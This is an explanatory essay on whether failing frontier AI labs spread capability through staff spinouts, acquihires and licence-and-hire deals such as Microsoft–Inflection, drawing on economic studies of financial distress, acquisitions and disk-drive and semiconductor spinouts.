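# Do Ambitious AI Labs That Fail Spread Capabilities Through Staff Spinouts?

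## What counts as a failed AI lab, a spinout and a spread of capability?

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models as capable as any in existence, or tries to. It needs a lot of computing power, large datasets, and people who know how to use both to train a working model. Some labs try to reach the frontier and fail, or reach it and then fall behind. Their computers and staff then go elsewhere, and the staff take much of what the lab learned with them. Economists have long studied the same process in older industries under the name "knowledge spillovers", in which one firm benefits from knowledge that another firm paid to develop.

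Capability know-how is what people need to know to train and run more capable AI models. Safety know-how is what they need to know to test such models, align them (make them act as intended), monitor them and govern them, including a company's review procedures. Capability spreads when more organisations become able to train and run a model of a given level. A team that moves together from one company to another does not by itself increase that number, although it may make the new employer much stronger.

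The question matters more for a lab founded for safety reasons. Its founders accept the risks of building advanced AI because they believe they will handle it more carefully than others, but if the lab fails, those others may gain what its staff learned. Whether the attempt did good or harm then depends partly on how much safety know-how departing staff take with them along with their capability know-how.

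### Spinouts and spin-offs

A spinout is a new company whose founders recently left an existing one, and which that existing company neither owns nor controls. The company they left is the parent firm, even if it opposed the new one. In 1957 eight scientists left the laboratory of William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, and went on to found Fairchild Semiconductor. *In Search of the Spin-Out Entrepreneur* (2022), a study of 120 spinouts, recounts that Shockley considered this a betrayal. In a spin-off, the parent's management deliberately turns a unit into an independent business for strategic reasons and keeps a tie to it, such as a block of shares. An AI company that moved its robotics group into a new firm and kept 40 per cent of the equity would have created a spin-off, even if all the group's engineers had been about to resign.

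Scholars do not follow this usage consistently. Many write "spinoff" for what *Employee spinouts along the value chain* (Adams, Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues, 2024) calls an employee spinout, and *Reviewing the employee spinout literature* lists the definitions of key concepts among the points on which research conflicts. A strict definition, common in management research, includes only companies that a former employee founds within a year of leaving and that compete in the parent's industry. Both conditions cause problems. For example, an employee can found a company before leaving, as Steve Wozniak did when he kept his job at Hewlett-Packard for several months after he and his partners had filed the papers for Apple.

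The industry condition matters even more. Among 1,175 startups that entered artificial intelligence between 1980 and 2014, Adams and colleagues found that 10 per cent were spinouts from other AI firms, 28 per cent from industries that use AI, and 24 per cent from supplier industries such as chips. Spinouts therefore make up a tenth of the startups if the parent must be an AI firm, and about three fifths if it can come from any of these industries. Few AI companies existed in those years to produce spinouts, and the figures predate today's large models. Spinouts that stay in AI matter most for the spread of frontier capability, but a researcher who leaves to found a drug-discovery company also takes the skill of training models to a place that may have lacked it.

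Spinouts are a common way for companies to begin. Hirakawa et al. (2010), who could separate spinouts from employer-initiated divestitures in Brazilian data, found that spinouts made up about a third of new firms with five or more employees between 1995 and 2001.

### Five ways to fail

An ambitious lab has failed when it no longer pursues frontier AI under its own control, regardless of how much money it has. This can happen in five ways.

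The clearest kind of failure is insolvency. The lab cannot pay its debts, an administrator sells any assets that have a buyer, and the staff look for other work. A period of financial distress comes first, when the lab cannot easily meet its obligations or pay for worthwhile projects, and staff may start to leave well before the lab becomes insolvent.

Another is the sale of the whole company, including its contracts, intellectual property, customers and debts. People in the industry call the sale an "acquihire" when the buyer mainly wants the staff, but it works legally like any other acquisition.

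A licence-and-hire deal avoids those mechanics. A large company hires most of a startup's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Lawyers usually call this a "reverse acquihire", and *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) counts five notable ones in the AI sector in two years. The most detailed account is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees. It paid for a non-exclusive licence, which left Inflection free to license the same technology to others. It also paid for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims over the hiring. Finally, it enlarged an existing line of credit and agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for technical support during a transition.

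The waiver and the licence matter most for the spread of know-how. Microsoft told the regulator that it took the licence so that the people it had hired could use their know-how without risking a lawsuit. According to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, the startup often uses the licence fee to pay off its investors. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, points out that such deals usually leave the remaining employees behind financially, which gives these employees, who also have know-how, a reason to consider leaving.

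It is not always clear whether a startup that signs such a deal has failed. *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026), by the law firm Torys, describes how these deals began as a way to salvage failed startups and later came to be used for multibillion-dollar transactions. Opinions differ on the Inflection deal. A September 2026 article published by the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of the American states, calls Inflection a formidable early entrant that nobody had seen as struggling. The Competition and Markets Authority found that Inflection's chatbot had a very small share of use in Britain and had not been able to materially increase or maintain its user numbers. The regulator's account of the business deserves more weight because it had read both companies' internal documents. On either account,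 Inflection's own attempt to develop frontier AI was over.

Absorption is a less visible change, in which a larger firm dissolves a lab that it already owns, or has just bought, into its own research division. Ownership may not change at the time. The lab loses its separate leadership and agenda, along with any review procedures of its own.

Finally, a lab can stop trying to build frontier models but survive as a business, perhaps even a profitable one. One lab can fail in two of these ways at once. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) describes how Inflection's staff went to Microsoft and the company then appointed new leaders, who changed its direction.

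Insolvency is likely to scatter a team across many employers and some new companies, whereas a sale, an absorption or a licence-and-hire deal puts most of it in one place, at least at first. The Competition and Markets Authority took the view that Microsoft had obtained a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", which it could not have obtained by hiring people individually on the open market.

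### How know-how leaves a lab

Know-how can leave a lab in five ways: staff found companies, rivals hire staff, written material and code get out, somebody obtains the model weights, or outsiders copy the products.

Founders and hires carry much the same knowledge, but a founder builds a new organisation around it, while a hire adds it to an existing one. Some of that knowledge may reach a prospective employer before anyone changes jobs. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, and alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from prospective hires, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

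Written material ranges from published papers to internal reports and training code. The most sensitive part is algorithmic secrets, which are insights that let a developer train a powerful model with fewer resources or unlock a new capability. Developers increasingly keep these unpublished for commercial reasons, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that protecting them from theft is probably more neglected than protecting model weights. People can carry a short secret in memory without stealing a file, so the spread of written material overlaps with the movement of people.

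Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy can run and adapt the model without knowing how to make one. Some labs publish their weights and designs, and others build on them. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it trained a small language model, notes that the Chinese model Kimi K2 started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, and the first Qwen models from that of Meta's Llama. It advises newcomers to start from an existing design too, because a proven one includes years of other people's corrections.

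Competitors can learn from a product even when its maker publishes nothing about it. They can put questions to a model and train their own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Hugging Face reproduces results for Phi-4-Mini, a small Microsoft model that at first solved 10 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. It solved 30 per cent after training on reasoning text written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and 43 per cent after a further round of fine-tuning on such text. A product also shows competitors that it can be built. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, discussing how much easier it would now be to build GPT-4 from scratch, called merely knowing that others have done something "a huge cheat code" (quoted in Okemwa, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*).

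This copying can happen without anyone resigning, but only if the lab is still releasing products or once released something that outsiders could keep.

### Tacit knowledge

Much of what people take with them when they leave a lab is tacit knowledge, which is held in people's skills and a team's habits and is hard to write down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, explains that people acquire it by doing the work and by working beside someone more experienced. Written instructions do not replace it, because a reader usually needs some tacit knowledge to interpret them.

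For example, during Hugging Face's training run, the team replaced the program that feeds text to the model, and the loss curve became noisier. This curve shows the model's prediction error and should fall smoothly. Noise like this can have many causes, but someone remembered "an old debugging war" from a few years earlier, when the code had shuffled the documents but not the passages within each batch. The team found that the new program was reading each document straight through, so a single long, poor-quality file could fill a whole batch and make the error jump. Reshuffling the data took about an hour. A team without that memory might have spent days checking the hardware, which Hugging Face's engineers had wrongly suspected in an earlier problem on the same run.

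The example also has a limit, since Hugging Face published the story and anyone can now read it. Tacit knowledge becomes written knowledge whenever an engineer publishes it. To catch one fault, the engineers also relied on saved copies of a smaller predecessor, which, unlike their memories, they could not lawfully take with them if they left. After about a trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads), they compared the new model with those copies and found that it was doing worse than the predecessor had at the same stage. They traced the fault to a wrongly set random seed and restarted training from the beginning.

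The Competition and Markets Authority similarly reasoned that AI technology can become obsolete quickly, and that intellectual property is unlikely to keep its value for a competitive product unless a team with the right expertise goes on developing it. A group of employees and their know-how may therefore count as a business in British merger law, even if nothing else changes hands. When a lab fails, its documents and code lose value fast once the team has gone, and the team's habits may not survive if its members scatter across many companies.

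### Why counting departures does not answer the question

Some of the people who left a failed lab would have left anyway, so a list of its former staff and where they went doesn't measure how much capability spread because the lab failed. People also leave successful labs. Google lost the researcher Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in the summer of 2026, Axios reported.

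What matters is the added spread: the spread of know-how that a lab's failure causes, beyond what would have happened had the lab survived. With invented numbers for a lab of 100 researchers:

If the lab fails, 80 of its staff use their know-how elsewhere within two years. If it survives, 30 do so anyway, so the added spread from failure is 80 − 30 = 50 people.

Researchers can look up the 80 on professional networking sites, though it takes time, but they can't look up the 30, because it describes what would have happened if the lab had not failed. Merger regulators face the same difficulty with what they call the counterfactual, the situation that would have existed without the deal. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's article, nobody can observe the counterfactual to a licence-and-hire deal with certainty, since a promising startup might have failed, changed course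 or grown into a serious competitor. Researchers can only estimate the 30, for example from departures at similar labs that survived.

Counting the people who leave is also a rough measure of spread. A researcher from a leading lab may bring little new to another leading lab but a great deal to a company that has never trained a large model. The count also leaves out what a lab that survives keeps teaching outsiders through its papers and products. If the lab would have taught outsiders enough, its failure can lead to less spread than its survival would have.

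## Who leaves a company in trouble, and where do they go?

Economists have estimated how many more people leave ordinary companies because of financial distress, by comparing staff at distressed firms with staff at similar firms that were doing better. Others have followed employees after a larger company bought their startup.

A company's distress may or may not lead its employees to found new companies. A project that depends on the firm's own equipment has little value elsewhere and may end when the firm can no longer pay for it. But if a project depends on what an employee knows, the employee can continue it in a new company, because a firm does not own its employees' skills. Distress may also discourage employees from founding companies, since a pay cut or the fear of losing a job can make them less willing to take risks.

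### Founders from indebted companies

Babina (2020), in *Destructive Creation at Work*, used US Census records to find out which of these effects is stronger. The records show where people worked and what they earned, so she could follow employees of public companies into new firms founded between 1990 and 2008. She counted those who became one of the five highest earners at a firm less than three years old, a group that includes important early employees as well as founders. On average, 1.5 per cent of employees made this move within three years.

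Comparing troubled firms directly with healthy ones would be misleading, because employees may leave a firm that has run out of good ideas, and the loss of good employees may itself cause the trouble. Babina therefore studied unexpected industry-wide slumps, in which sales had shrunk over two years and share prices had fallen by more than 30 per cent. Firms already deep in debt suffer most in a slump, because they must keep paying their lenders out of a smaller income. She compared departures from more and less indebted firms in the same industry and year, using each firm's own record at other times as a baseline.

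After a slump, one standard deviation more debt predicted a 21 per cent increase in departures to startups. One standard deviation here means extra debt worth 21.5 per cent of a firm's assets. The increase sounds large, but it involves few people. For a firm with 1,000 employees:

Of 1,000 employees, 15 (1.5 per cent) normally join a startup's founding team within three years. The extra debt adds 0.32 percentage points (1.505 × 0.215), or about 3 people, bringing the total to 18.

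The added spread is the 3, not the 18.

The effect was larger in high-tech industries, where the same calculation gives about 5 extra founders per 1,000 employees, compared with 2 in other industries. Most of the extra founders stayed in their old employer's broad sector. Departures to startups in that sector rose by 41 per cent, from about 6 per 1,000 employees to 9. The effect came mainly from states less willing to enforce non-competes, contract terms that bar former employees from competing for some time.

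Babina could not reliably detect the extra departures one year after a slump. They peaked in the third year and had stopped by the fourth, so an early count of a troubled firm's spinouts would have missed most of them.

Founders who left distressed firms had earned more in their old jobs than founders who left other firms, and their startups grew faster. Among startups that survived for five years, one standard deviation more debt at the founder's old employer predicted about 4 per cent more employees. This average includes founders who would have left anyway, so the effect was probably larger for those who left because of the distress. The faster growth was in startups whose founders had earned more than the median at their old workplace. The evidence that startups from distressed firms also survived more often is weaker, and it was not statistically significant for founders as a whole.

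Babina also made a rough estimate that distressed firms lost 11.3 of every 100 jobs, and that the startups caused by this distress created 3.8, offsetting about 33 per cent of the loss. This figure is a poor guide to the spread of know-how because the average startup in the data had 11 employees in its first year, many of whom may never have worked for the distressed firm.

She found no significant increase in moves to established firms, but her estimate is too imprecise to show that distress sends people only to startups. The estimate is about 7 extra moves per 1,000 employees, more than twice the extra departures to founding teams, with a margin of error running from about 6 fewer moves to 20 more. Established firms could have taken several times as many of the extra leavers as startups did without the study detecting it.

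Babina found little support for other explanations of the result, such as that highly indebted firms are badly run or attract people who like risk. The result did not weaken when she took past profits into account. Departures from indebted firms had not been rising before the slumps, and they did not rise after industry booms.

### The most skilled leave first

Babina's records do not show whether people resigned or lost their jobs. This matters because employers choose whom to lay off, whereas people who resign often have good offers elsewhere.

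*Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021) uses Swedish data that come closer to an answer. For four decades Sweden required young men to take military enlistment tests, which covered reasoning and traits such as persistence and emotional stability. The paper links these scores to employment records from 2,448 firms that went bankrupt between 2003 and 2011, and from the same number of similar firms that did not. It counts people as top talent if their scores were in the highest 5 per cent at their own firm.

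In the three years before a bankruptcy, a worker's chance of leaving in a given year rose by an average of 6.7 percentage points. For top talent it rose by a further 4.2 points, making the increase about 65 per cent larger. The paper's statement that top talent is roughly 65 per cent more likely to leave refers to this difference, not to their overall chance of leaving. About 19 per cent of all workers in the sample left in any given year, so an extra 4.2 points is a little over a fifth of the usual rate. In a firm of 1,000 employees, the top 5 per cent is 50 people, so the extra 4.2 points means about two more departures among them each year.

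When Baghai and colleagues compared people only with others in the same firm and year, the extra departures of top talent fell to 2.0 points but remained statistically significant.

A Swedish law helped the researchers separate resignations from layoffs because it requires firms with 11 or more employees to lay off their newest staff first. Suppose 20 of a firm's 100 employees leave in one year. If all 20 were laid off, they should be the 20 who joined most recently, so any who had been there longer probably resigned. By this measure, about 28 per cent of the people who left firms in the three years before bankruptcy had probably resigned, and the share was about 3 percentage points higher for top talent.

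Top talent was also no more likely than other staff to become unemployed as bankruptcy approached. This is weaker evidence, because a skilled person who loses a job may find another before claiming benefits. Together with the layoff order, though, it makes resignation the more likely explanation.

Good people might also leave because a firm's business has no future, even if it can pay its debts. To test this, Baghai and colleagues looked at exporters hurt by a sharp rise in the Swedish krona against their customers' currencies. After such a shock, the likelihood of top talent leaving rose by 1.4 percentage points more at heavily indebted exporters than at those with little debt, where the shock had no measurable effect on whether top talent left.

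The Swedish figures are larger than Babina's partly because they are broader, including everyone who left without claiming unemployment benefits, whether for a startup or an established employer. Another reason is that a firm close to bankruptcy is usually in worse trouble than an indebted firm in a slump.

The failing Swedish firms kept hiring skilled people at about the usual rate, which was not enough to replace those who left. Distressed firms may struggle to hire faster because job seekers notice their condition. In *Boarding a Sinking Ship?*, Brown and Matsa (2016) studied applications to 40 well-known financial firms on an online job site in 2008 and 2009. They measured distress by the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a firm's failure to repay its debts. When the yearly price rose by 1,000 basis points, or 10 per cent of the insured sum, a given job attracted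 about 20 per cent fewer applications. A rise this large reflects serious trouble, as it corresponds to about a 17 percentage point increase in the chance of default within five years.

The applicants were also of lower quality, and this was particularly clear for jobs that required a degree. Lower pay does not explain this, since advertised salaries, if anything, rose when a firm was in distress. Brown and Matsa also found that a smaller share of applications came from people in other states, who would lose more than local applicants if the new job soon disappeared.

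A shortage of recruits has two opposite effects on the spread of know-how. It makes a firm's recovery less likely, which may cause more staff to leave. But it also means fewer new people learn the firm's methods and can later take them elsewhere.

### After a sale

A sale may save a startup from insolvency, but many of its staff soon leave. For *Predictable Exodus* (2019), J. Daniel Kim, now at the Wharton School, followed 230,000 employees of about 3,700 young high-tech companies that other firms bought between 1990 and 2011. Because new employees often leave early anyway, as *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* points out, Kim compared the acquired employees with regular hires of similar age and pay who joined the same buyers in the same year. In the first year, 34 per cent of the acquired employees left, compared with 12 per cent of the regular hires, though the gap later narrowed.

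Kim's 34 per cent excludes the roughly 10 per cent of acquired workers who did not stay with the buyer for at least two quarters. Of 1,000 acquired employees, about 100 would therefore be gone almost at once and about 300 of the other 900 would leave in the first year, so about 400 would soon be working elsewhere or not at all. These figures also exclude the founders and the staff who were there from the start. Kim could not separate resignations from dismissals, but those who left were not much more likely than departing ordinary hires to become unemployed.

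Kim's explanation is that ordinary employees of a startup do not choose its buyer, and many of them dislike working for a large company. He tested this by looking at where people who had left each startup earlier had gone. Acquired staff were most likely to leave the buyer if these former colleagues had tended to join other startups. Within three years, buyers lost about 12 percentage points more of the staff from the quarter of startups where this tendency was strongest than from the quarter where it was weakest. *Predictable Exodus* gives the example of Dialpad, an internet-calling company with 40 employees that Yahoo bought in 2005, mainly for its team. Almost all of them joined Yahoo, but more than 70 per cent left within three years, and Yahoo eventually closed the business they had come to build.

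The best-paid quarter of acquired staff left at especially high rates, but only after about two years. Kim suggests they were waiting for their shares to vest (become theirs to keep). If so, a count of departures one year after a sale would miss many of the people who know most.

Buyers who mainly want a startup's staff may keep more of them at first. Kim cites a study by Chatterji and Patro (2014) of about 100 such deals, in which roughly 90 per cent of the acquired engineers stayed for at least a year. His own sample also includes startups that firms bought for their technology or to remove a competitor. Not all the startups in his sample were in distress, so his results are better evidence of how a sale affects a team than of how failure does.

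Some of the people who leave start their own companies. In *Startup acquisitions, relocation, and employee entrepreneurship*, Kim (2022) found that employees of a startup become substantially more likely to do this after it is acquired, both in their own industry and in others. If the new owner doesn't want to develop their ideas, they have a reason to do it elsewhere. Founders and other top earners accounted for most of the increase. The effect was stronger when the buyer moved the startup to its own location, and largely disappeared when the startup stayed where it was. According to the Census Bureau working paper *Hiring through Startup Acquisitions*, many of the new companies appear to compete with the buyer. Selling a lab can therefore bring its know-how into one company and, a few years later, lead to new competitors with the same know-how.

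### How well do these findings fit AI labs?

The tests by Babina and by Baghai and colleagues rely on debt, but a young AI lab typically raises money by selling shares to investors. Such a lab can get into trouble without owing a bank anything, if investors refuse to put in more money while it still has to pay for computing power and salaries. Babina's explanation should still apply, because it requires only that a firm cannot afford worthwhile projects, whatever the reason.

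Babina offers some evidence for this broader reading. Using two standard indices of how hard it is for a firm to obtain money, she found that departures to startups were 7 to 13 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in difficulty, even without an industry slump. The index that uses only a firm's size and age gave the larger effect. But small young firms differ from large old ones in many ways, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison around slumps.

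Baghai and colleagues found that Swedish firms that rely heavily on skilled people borrow less, particularly if the skill is concentrated in a few people, possibly because these firms have more to lose from distress. The heavily indebted firms in both studies may therefore have been the ones that losing staff would harm least, and a lab that depends on a few dozen researchers could be hit harder. However, exporters with little debt kept their best people through a bad shock, which suggests that a lab with little debt might too. But an established exporter can often borrow to get through a bad year, while a lab that spends far more than it earns may find nobody willing to lend to it.

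Paying researchers in shares probably makes departures more sudden. While a lab's value is rising, researchers who leave early give up valuable unvested shares. If the value collapses, those shares are worth little and the researchers have less reason to stay, perhaps just when rivals are offering them jobs.

The cost of computing power is a bigger difference. Babina remarks that if General Motors runs short of cash, an employee is unlikely to start another General Motors, and that founding a company is easier in industries that need little capital, such as high-tech. But her data end long before anyone had to pay to train a frontier model. A frontier lab's need for capital is now closer to a carmaker's than to that of a 1990s software firm. Its former staff are therefore more likely to join an existing lab, or to found a company that needs less computing power, than to found another frontier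 lab. Babina's estimates are least precise for moves to established firms, so her study is least informative about what may be the main way frontier know-how spreads.

The people in her data also differ from AI researchers. They earned about $32,000 a year on average, almost half of the workplaces were in retail and wholesale, and her records did not cover California or Massachusetts. AI researchers probably start companies at a much higher rate than the 1.5 per cent in her data, and it's unclear how distress would change a higher rate. If 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees would normally leave to start companies (an invented figure), a 21 per cent increase would add 21 founders. If distress instead adds the same share of all employees as in Babina's data, it would add about 3.

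Babina also studied public companies in general, most of them economically healthy, rather than companies that closed. When a lab shuts down, everyone still there has to leave, so the added spread could be far greater than her figures suggest. The Swedish results imply that some of the most skilled people will already have left by then, so a count of leavers should start well before the lab formally closes.

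A licence-and-hire deal also differs from the sales Kim studied because the buyer has to offer people jobs individually, as Microsoft did with Inflection's staff. Those who don't want to work for a large company can refuse. If Kim is right that acquired employees leave because they didn't choose their employer, fewer of those who accept should leave in the first year, but more of the team may go elsewhere at the start.

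## What do founders take from their former employer?

A researcher who leaves a failing lab to found a company spreads capability only if what they learned at the lab lets the company do something it otherwise couldn't. Economists who study spinouts call this inheritance. In their account, a spinout begins with much of its parent firm's knowledge of technology and customers, because its founders used that knowledge every day and keep it when they leave. Spinouts should therefore do better than start-ups whose founders are new to the industry, and stronger parent firms should produce stronger spinouts.

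Both predictions hold in many industries. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, reviewed studies of cars, tyres, semiconductors, disk drives, lasers and several other industries. In most of them, better firms had more spinouts and better ones, and spinouts outperformed other new companies. But the same pattern would appear if good firms hired people who would found good companies anywhere. If spinout founders acquired their skills at a failed lab, the lab created capability that its failure then spread. If they were already exceptional when they joined, the lab may have added little to what they would have done elsewhere.

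### Inheritance among disk-drive makers

The most detailed evidence comes from disk drive makers, which *Knowledge Transfer through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) followed from 1977 to 1997. Of the 153 firms that entered the industry in that period, 40 were spinouts. All their founders had held senior jobs at the parent firm, and 72 per cent had worked in research or production. Drives improved quickly in these years and shrank from 14 inches across to 1.8, which opened new markets such as personal computers and laptops.

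Agarwal and colleagues gave each firm two scores. For technology, they divided the storage density of a firm's best drive in each size by that of the densest drive of the same size on the market, then averaged the results. A firm that matches the densest drive in every size it makes scores 1. For market pioneering, they took the share of new sizes that a firm began selling in the first year they were on the market, so a firm that did this for two out of three new sizes scores 0.67.

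A parent's scores in the year before a spinout's founding predicted the spinout's scores throughout its life. The effect is statistically clear but modest. If one parent scores 0.9 on technology and another scores 0.4, the stronger parent's spinout would score about 0.075 higher (0.15 × 0.5), which is a third of a standard deviation. Spinouts also scored 0.14 higher on technology and 0.17 higher on pioneering than new companies whose founders came from outside the industry. They survived at a higher rate than any other kind of entrant, even when the scores were equal, so founders probably also brought useful things the scores don't measure, such as contacts.

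Two of the study's figures need careful interpretation. Only 4 of the 40 spinouts started with a lower technology score than their parent, but a firm that makes several sizes must keep up in all of them to score well, while a new firm with one product must keep up in only one. Agarwal and colleagues also report that 33 per cent of spinouts from pioneering parents became pioneers, compared with 6.8 per cent of spinouts from other parents. Franco and Filson (2000), in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, give the counts for the same industry as 5 of 15 spinouts from pioneering parents and 12 of the 177 other firms. Since 12 out of 177 is 6.8 per cent, that figure evidently covers the rest of the industry, most of which was not spinouts. Part of the gap may therefore be an advantage that all spinouts had, whoever their parent was.

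Individual cases are clearer evidence that founders took specific techniques with them. The founders of Dastek, for example, built drives with thin-film recording heads, a technology they had learned at IBM.

### Strong research and a weak product

Agarwal and colleagues expected most spinouts to come from firms that invented more than they sold. Engineers grow frustrated when managers shelve their inventions, and a new company can sell an invention that nobody else is selling. The founders of Conner Peripherals came from Seagate and Miniscribe, which had each developed a 3.5-inch drive and decided not to market it. Other firms, such as Quantum and Control Data, tried to keep such people by setting up subsidiaries to sell into new markets before their own staff could.

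The data broadly support this. A higher score on either measure raised the chance of a spinout in the following year, but the two effects did not add up. The estimates imply the following for a firm whose technology score rises by one standard deviation, or 0.23:

If the firm has no record of pioneering, it has e^(3.72 × 0.23) ≈ 2.4 times as many spinouts a year. If it has pioneered every new size, it has e^((3.72 − 3.84) × 0.23) ≈ 0.97 times as many, which is almost no change.

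Agarwal and colleagues conclude that firms strong in both technology and bringing it to market quickly produce fewer spinouts than firms strong in only one. This slightly overstates their evidence. A firm with top scores in both would have only about 22 per cent fewer spinouts than one with a top score in technology alone, and the difference is of borderline statistical significance. A safer conclusion is that strong research leads to many spinouts when a firm is slow to sell the results, but to few extra ones when it is quick.

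An AI lab with excellent research and a late or unpopular product resembles the disk-drive firms that produced the most spinouts. It should produce more spinouts than an equally capable lab that turns its research into products, and the difference should appear before it runs short of money. Financial distress would then cause more departures, though many of the researchers may join rivals instead of founding companies because frontier models are expensive to train.

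The disk-drive results also suggest that it matters when founders leave. If a spinout inherits what its parent knew in the year before the spinout was founded, researchers who leave while a lab is near the frontier take more with them than those who leave after it has fallen behind.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that founders pass on know-how more effectively than hired staff do, because a founder oversees the whole company and gains from sharing what they know, while an employee may guard it. This is plausible, but the study did not track hired staff. It compared spinouts with other kinds of new firm, some of which may also have hired experienced people, so it can't show whether a lab's know-how would transfer better to a spinout than to an established rival.

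### Employees who pay to learn

It may seem odd that a firm would teach its methods to people who can leave and compete with it. Franco and Filson's explanation is that employees pay for the lesson in advance by accepting lower wages. In their model, a researcher can work outside the industry, work for a firm in it, or run a firm. Each year at a firm brings some chance of learning what the firm knows, after which the researcher can use that knowledge to compete. A more advanced firm has more to teach and can therefore pay less:

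wage = outside wage − β × λ × (value of the employer's know-how − value of the researcher's own)

Here λ is the chance of learning the employer's know-how within the year, and β is the weight that the researcher gives to next year's income compared with this year's. The two values are what a person with that know-how can expect to earn from then on. With invented numbers:

$100,000 − 0.9 × 0.1 × ($500,000 − $200,000) = $73,000

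The researcher gives up $27,000 a year for a one-in-ten chance of acquiring know-how that is worth $300,000 more than their own.

On this view, the parent company has no grievance when an employee leaves, because the employee has already paid for the knowledge by accepting a lower wage. Franco and Filson prove that in their model the market reaches the best possible outcome without government help, and that faster learning by employees makes society better off. High salaries at AI labs are consistent with this, since the wage only has to be lower than what the same person could earn where there is less to learn. But the proof counts only gains to producers and consumers. If wider access to frontier capabilities puts other people at risk, researchers' wages don't reflect that risk.

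Franco and Filson also tested the model on disk drives. Increasing a firm's technology score from 0.25 to 0.75 raised its chance of a spinout in a given year from 11 to 18 per cent. Firms that made more kinds of drive did not have significantly more spinouts, so the result is not just due to large firms having more employees who could leave.

The model correctly predicted that spinouts with good technology of their own would last longer, but it wrongly predicted the same for spinouts whose parents had good technology. If anything, those closed sooner. Franco and Filson suggest that technical know-how was hard to copy, and that raising storage density took so much time and money that only large, established firms succeeded at it. A founder who has learned to train AI models on tens of thousands of chips could have the same trouble, because much of that skill is useless to a company that cannot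 afford that many chips.

### Leaving over a disagreement

Employees may have valuable know-how for years without leaving. Klepper and Thompson collected accounts of the leading spinouts in the car, semiconductor and laser industries to find out what makes them go. Many of the founders had lost an argument about what their employer should do. At the laser maker Spectra-Physics, for example, a research manager saw more promise in a miniature version of the company's helium-neon laser than his employer saw in it. He left with two others to found Uniphase, and their work led to the hand-held scanner.

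Klepper and Thompson built a model on this idea. Each firm looks for the best strategy, θ, which nobody knows, and picks a strategy, x. The firm is worth:

value = A − (θ − x)²

A is the firm's value under a perfect strategy, and the loss in value grows with the square of the strategy's error. Each manager receives some evidence about θ and shares their view, and the firm adopts a weighted average of these views. People who share all their evidence and trust it equally should end up agreeing, so Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager has better evidence than the rest and that the others cannot recognise this. The manager leaves once the squared gap between their preferred strategy and the firm's reaches the cost of founding a company.

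Suppose strategies lie on a scale from 0 to 10, the firm has chosen 3, and an engineer believes 7 is right. In the engineer's view, the firm is losing (7 − 3)² = 16 units of value. The engineer leaves if founding a company costs 10 units and stays if it costs 20. At the frontier of AI that cost is very high, so in the model only large disagreements lead to new frontier labs. The model omits the option of joining a rival that already agrees with the engineer.

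The model helps explain why spinouts become more common when a firm changes hands or hires a chief executive from outside. Insiders lose influence over strategy, so the gap between their views and the firm's grows. In cars, biotechnology, lasers and semiconductors, firms had more spinouts around the time a buyer from another industry acquired them. When the buyer came from the same industry, this happened only in cars and lasers. If AI follows the same pattern, selling a lab to a company with little AI experience would lead to at least as many spinouts as selling it to another AI developer, and possibly more.

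Thompson and Chen (2011) point out in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* that many spinouts began because the parent was abandoning an old idea, so founders don't always leave with a new one. A lab that gives up on frontier models for business software could lose researchers this way while it still has plenty of money.

### Shockley Semiconductor and Fairchild

The eight scientists who left William Shockley's laboratory in 1957 had quarrelled with him over strategy and management. According to Klepper and Thompson, the strategic disagreement was about silicon transistors, which the eight wanted to pursue. They had the technical knowledge but needed money. Fairchild Camera and Instrument, a defence contractor on Long Island, provided it in return for an option to buy the new company, which it later exercised.

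The eight drew on what they had inherited from their former employer, but built it into a new company because of disagreements there. They left as a group, so they also kept their habits of working together. Their company, Fairchild Semiconductor, co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one chip, and led the industry alongside Texas Instruments.

Fairchild then lost people in much the same way. Gordon Moore, its head of research and one of the original eight, did not at first see the full potential of integrated circuits, and in 1961 two groups of founders and senior staff left to work on them at Amelco and Signetics. Fairchild kept research apart from manufacturing and answered to a distant owner, and it became less and less able to turn inventions into products. In 1968 Moore left with Robert Noyce, who ran the company, to found Intel. Jerry Sanders, the head of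 marketing, left a year later to found AMD after clashing with a chief executive hired from outside. Klepper and Thompson count 24 spinouts from Fairchild. Six of them were among the 13 leading semiconductor spinouts founded in Silicon Valley between 1957 and 1986.

Shockley's laboratory appears on that list as a parent only once. Most of the later spread came from Fairchild, a company that had succeeded technically and was still operating when the founders left, though many of them left while it was in decline. Fairchild would not have existed without the quarrel at Shockley's laboratory. If Shockley had agreed to pursue silicon transistors, the eight might have stayed, and what they knew might have reached other companies much later. A count of a failed lab's direct spinouts would miss the companies that later came out of those spinouts.

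One case is not enough to show how often this happens. Economists study Fairchild because it had so many successful descendants, and they rarely write about laboratories whose departing staff achieved little.

### Did founders learn their skills or already have them?

In Klepper and Thompson's model, a gifted manager improves the parent's results before leaving and the spinout's results afterwards. Good parents would therefore have good spinouts even if founders learned nothing from their employer, which is a problem for the inheritance account. Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of parents' and spinouts' scores does not rule out this explanation.

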